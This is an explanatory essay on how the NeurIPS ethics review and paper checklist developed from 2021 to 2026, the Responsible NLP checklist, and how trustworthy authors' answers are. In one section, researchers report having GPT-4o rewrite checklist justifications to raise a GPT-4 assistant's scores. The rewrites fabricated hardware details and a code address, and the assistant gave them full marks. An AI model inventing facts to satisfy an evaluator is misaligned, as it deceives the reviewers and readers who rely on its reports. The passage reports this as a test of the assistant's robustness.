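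Ethics reviewers also disagreed. When two of them reviewed the same paper, they split on whether it had any ethical issue in about 26% of cases. Both saw no issue in about 35%, and both saw one in the remaining 39%. This is clearly better than chance, since random answers given at the same rates would split about half the time. They agreed less on whether authors had dealt with an issue. In about 35% of cases, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge it and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately.

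Some reviewers flagged papers unnecessarily because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented. Others reported plagiarism, which the form mistakenly listed as an ethics review matter. Flagged papers had an acceptance rate of 16%, compared with 25.6% overall, but the unnecessary flags make this difference hard to interpret. Ethical concerns may have hurt some papers' chances, but reviewers may also have been more likely to flag weak papers.

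Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for terms related to surveillance and generating faces or voices. They found several kinds of problem papers that no reviewer had flagged, and recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically and earlier. They could not estimate how many other papers reviewers had missed.

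Reviewers flagged main-track papers at similar rates in the next two years, 3.48% in 2022 and 3.20% in 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023). The 2022 count is uncertain, because NeurIPS (2023) gives 362 papers but Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported 419 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, including 103 with no apparent ethical issue. They too had to search for keywords to find papers reviewers had missed. The 2023 ethics review chairs took the falling rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But that year they began requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, which may have discouraged careless flags.

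NeurIPS did not require ethics reviewers to read a flagged paper in full, but according to the 2021 retrospective, they struggled to judge whether authors had reflected enough on ethical issues unless they read the whole paper. The chairs wrote that the pointers authors gave in the checklist "were not enough". They added that designated sections on negative societal impact and limitations make the task easier, though a full reading might still be necessary. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs had dropped the requirement for a separate impact section eight months earlier.

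## What became of the checklist after 2021, and can its answers be trusted?

NeurIPS kept the paper checklist and made it stricter. By 2026, a paper without one faced desk rejection, authors had to justify every answer, and the conference published the completed checklist with each accepted paper. The 2026 template includes a question about both positive and negative effects on society, though authors still don't have to write a separate section on them.

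### From 2021 to 2026

The year of each change is uncertain. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues reprint the 2024 questions and note that they carried over from previous years, so NeurIPS probably did most of the rewriting by 2023. *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces the template's instructions, including the rules on desk rejection and publication, so both rules existed by August 2025.

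| | 2021 | 2026 | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 18 | 16 | 2026 (15 in 2024) |
| Missing checklist | Authors had to complete it | Desk rejection | 2025 |
| Justification of answers | Optional | One or two sentences each, even for "n/a" | 2024 |
| Publication with the paper | Authors' choice | Required | 2025 |
| Societal impact | Negative only | Positive and negative | 2024 |
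| Safeguards for releasing risky data or models | No question | One question | 2024 |
| Consent; personal information or offensive content | Two questions | No separate questions | 2024 |
| Use of language models in the core methods | No question | One question | 2026 |

The rule on justifications brings back a little of the 2020 mandate. Authors who answer "no" or "n/a" on societal impact have to explain why the paper doesn't discuss it or why the work has none. Every accepted paper should therefore come with at least a sentence about societal impact, even if it only gives a reason for not discussing it.

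NeurIPS also tells authors roughly how far ahead to look. They should point out a harm if their work leads to it by a "direct path". For example, someone who improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but someone who improves a general training algorithm needn't mention that it could help others build such generators faster. This partly settles the problem the 2021 program chairs raised about indirect impacts, mostly by excusing researchers who work on general methods from discussing them.

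Answering "no" to a checklist question is still not normally grounds for rejection. But NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably if the question concerns the accuracy of the main claims or reproducibility. It gives no such warning about societal impact.

The checklist became less specific when it lost the two questions on people's data. NeurIPS still tells authors to discuss consent, but it does so in the guidelines under the question on new assets. Its code of ethics covers privacy. A team that used people's photographs without asking them would no longer have to answer "no" to a question about consent, and would instead have to notice the issue in the guidelines or the code.

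Much of the 2021 design has survived. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section titled "broader impacts" and can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. It still tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. The handbook links to a blog post that explains the motivation for the checklist. This is presumably the 2021 post by Beygelzimer and her co-chairs, because NeurIPS's 2025 answers to authors' questions recommend that post for the same purpose. The handbook also keeps the narrower 2021 scope, since it mentions only negative impacts, while the template covers both positive and negative impacts.

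### The Responsible NLP checklist

The NeurIPS checklist also spread to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has a Responsible NLP checklist that it describes as "largely based on" the 2021 NeurIPS one and two earlier NLP checklists. The program chairs of NAACL 2022 developed the Responsible NLP checklist with several colleagues. A year earlier, the NeurIPS checklist had itself drawn partly on NAACL's ethics questions.

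The ACL Rolling Review checklist's question on societal impact is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" As at NeurIPS, authors can answer "no" if they justify it. But ACL Rolling Review also expects them to discuss limitations and any positive or negative societal impacts in the paper itself. It desk-rejects submissions that systematically fail to give either a section number or a justification. Authors originally filled in the checklist as a separate PDF, but since February 2024 they have filled it in on the submission form.

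In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a major NLP conference, would publish authors' checklist answers with accepted papers, and that later ACL conferences would do the same. The organizers hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew others could read their answers. EMNLP may not have been the first to do this. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, had recommended publishing the answers to hold authors accountable, and wrote that the ACL's 2023 conference was going to do so.

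### Are the answers on reproducibility accurate?

Magnusson and colleagues ran the largest study of how authors fill in such checklists, but it covers an older NLP checklist that asked only about reproducibility. They analyzed 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, after excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to up to 19 items, such as whether they gave a link to their code or the number of parameters in each model. Of all the answers, 62.7% were "yes".

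Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, except for those with "yes" for every item. These made up between 4.5% and 7.3% of submissions at each conference, and their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below average. For all those answers to be true, a paper would have to present new data, link to its code and report every detail on the list. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked "yes" throughout because it was the quickest way to complete the form. The low acceptance rates also suggest that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than the checklist answers.

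One item worked as an attention check. It asked whether the paper clearly described its model or method, which nearly every paper does, and 96.3% of authors answered "yes". This shows that few people marked everything "no" or "n/a" out of protest, but the result can't be used to identify anyone who marked everything "yes".

Magnusson and colleagues could not compare the answers with the papers because the data was anonymous. To estimate the error roughly, they used the 2019 NeurIPS program, where reviewers could confirm only about seven in ten claims to have supplied code. In the NLP data, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code. If NLP authors overstated this at the same rate, the true share would be about 33%. That estimate is probably too low, since some NeurIPS reviewers may have missed the link, and some NLP authors answered "yes" because they planned to release code later.

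Many authors did admit to gaps. For 650 papers, 14.1% of the submissions with new data, they answered "no" when asked whether they had described how they collected the data. Some of these papers didn't provide the data either, which left reviewers very little to assess. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of that group, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. An honest "no" therefore didn't rule out acceptance, though these figures can't show how much it hurt a paper's chances.

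Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting seemed to have increased on eight of ten items. But the later figures came from authors and the earlier ones from people who had read the papers, so some of the increase may just be overclaiming. Rates then barely changed from one conference to the next. At the two conferences that asked reviewers about the checklist, 77% of the responses rated it somewhat or very useful.

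### An AI assistant for the checklist

If authors are unreliable, a language model could check their answers against the paper. Goldberg and colleagues tried this at NeurIPS 2024 with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions, the model received the author's answer and justification, the guidelines and the text of the paper, and returned comments and a score. Authors volunteered to use it before the deadline, and reviewers never saw the results. The assistant processed 234 submissions of 184 different papers, some of which were submitted more than once.

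Every author got advice from the assistant to improve at least 8 of the 15 answers, and more than half were advised to improve 12 or more. Warnings this common don't help much in finding the bad answers. Of the 52 authors who described problems in a survey, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. In one case, the feedback requested details of the setup for what was only a thought experiment. Five authors found the advice useful but had no room left in the paper to follow it.

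Still, of the 63 people who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% said that it was useful and that they would change something. Most users didn't complete the second survey, and all were volunteers, so NeurIPS authors in general might be less enthusiastic. Even these volunteers had expected more from it.

The changes were mostly to the checklist. Of 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned better justifications and only 6 mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Goldberg and colleagues also compared the first and second versions of 40 resubmitted checklists. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of them and at least one answer in 22. Over half of the rewritten justifications were more than twice as long as the originals. Longer justifications may help reviewers find things, but they don't necessarily mean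 a better paper.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could get higher scores from the assistant without changing their papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite only the justifications, using the assistant's feedback and three attempts. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained fabrications, such as hardware that wasn't in the paper or a made-up web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

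GPT-4 is now an old model, so the complaints about accuracy are a poor guide to what an assistant could do in 2026. Gaming may remain a problem for longer, because authors have access to better models too. It matters less while only authors see the feedback, since an author who fools the assistant gains nothing, but it would matter a great deal if NeurIPS used the scores to decide which papers to reject.

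### Does a checklist verify anything?

Keita and Homan make a more basic objection in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (first published in May 2026), arguing that "the checklist verifies intention, not execution". An author who invented all the results can truthfully say that the paper reports error bars and training details, and reviewers don't have time to rerun the experiments. The 2024 assistant has the same weakness, because it can check whether a paper contains error bars but not whether they came from real runs.

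Keita and Homan want conferences to require a record that ties the reported numbers to an actual computation. Their own tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside an experiment and records the code, the output and hardware activity. It then sends a digital fingerprint of that record to an independent service, which signs it so that anyone can detect later changes. They are promoting their own tool, but they are frank about its limits. Authors could still hide runs they made without it, someone who controls the computer's operating system could feed the tool false readings, and a genuine record can come from a badly designed experiment.

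Keita and Homan are right that a checklist can't detect fraud. If anything, they give it too much credit, since answering "yes" 16 times just to get past the form doesn't show good intentions either. The 2021 program chairs wanted the checklist to prompt reflection and disclosure and never presented it as a fraud detector. The 2026 handbook still describes it as a way to help authors reflect. Keita and Homan accept that it reminds authors to think about reproducibility. That reminder can help an honest author who forgot to report the number of runs, even if it doesn't stop a dishonest one.

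That defense is limited, however, because NeurIPS also tells authors that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. A wrong answer does little damage if it serves only as a reminder, but an answer that influences a decision should be accurate. Signed records could help make answers about experimental results more accurate, but they wouldn't help with the question on societal impact, because no computation can show whether an author has thought seriously about misuse.

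### Answers about societal impact

The best recent evidence on that question comes from NLP. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzed the published checklists of 3,124 papers from EMNLP 2025, 1,809 of them in the main track. Authors complied more with the questions on reproducibility than with those on ethics and societal impact, and over half disregarded the question about risks.

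This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that publishing the answers would make authors discuss harms, because the authors apparently knew that their answers would become public. But it doesn't show that the answers were false, since an author who doesn't discuss harms and says so has filled in the form correctly. Some of the papers may also have been too theoretical to raise particular risks. There seems to be no similar count for NeurIPS, though the conference now publishes the answers.

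The 2024 trial offers a little evidence from NeurIPS itself. Many volunteers marked the impact question "n/a", and three of those who submitted a second checklist had changed that answer to "yes". They may have added a discussion of impacts or realized that the paper already had one. The assistant's scores on the code of ethics question were particularly unreliable, varying about as much across repeated assessments of the same paper as they did between different papers.

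Some papers from late 2026 answer "no" under the current rules. For example, *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), which is about models that divide images into regions, explains that it focuses on a technical problem and that any impacts are indirect and depend on how others use such models. The 2021 chairs had described this difficulty, and the guidelines largely accept it as a reason for answering "no".

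In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) present a statistical method that lets researchers check their results repeatedly as data comes in, without raising the risk of a false positive. They answered "no" because they had briefly mentioned a benefit, less misuse of statistics, but "did not address any negative societal impacts". They gave no reason for leaving these out, although the guidelines ask for one.

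*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) has a more revealing answer. Li, Liang and Raj, who work at Meta, built AI agents that design and test changes to the model behind a large search system. Their paper's "Broader Impact" section covers how engineers' jobs will change, who deserves credit for the agents' discoveries and how to verify them. In the checklist, they answered "no" and explained in one sentence that the section lacked an equally concrete discussion of risks. Readers can learn more about what might go wrong from that sentence than from the section, because it names five risks: a badly specified goal for the agents, overfitting, unsafe changes to the model, greater use of computing power, and unequal effects on users.
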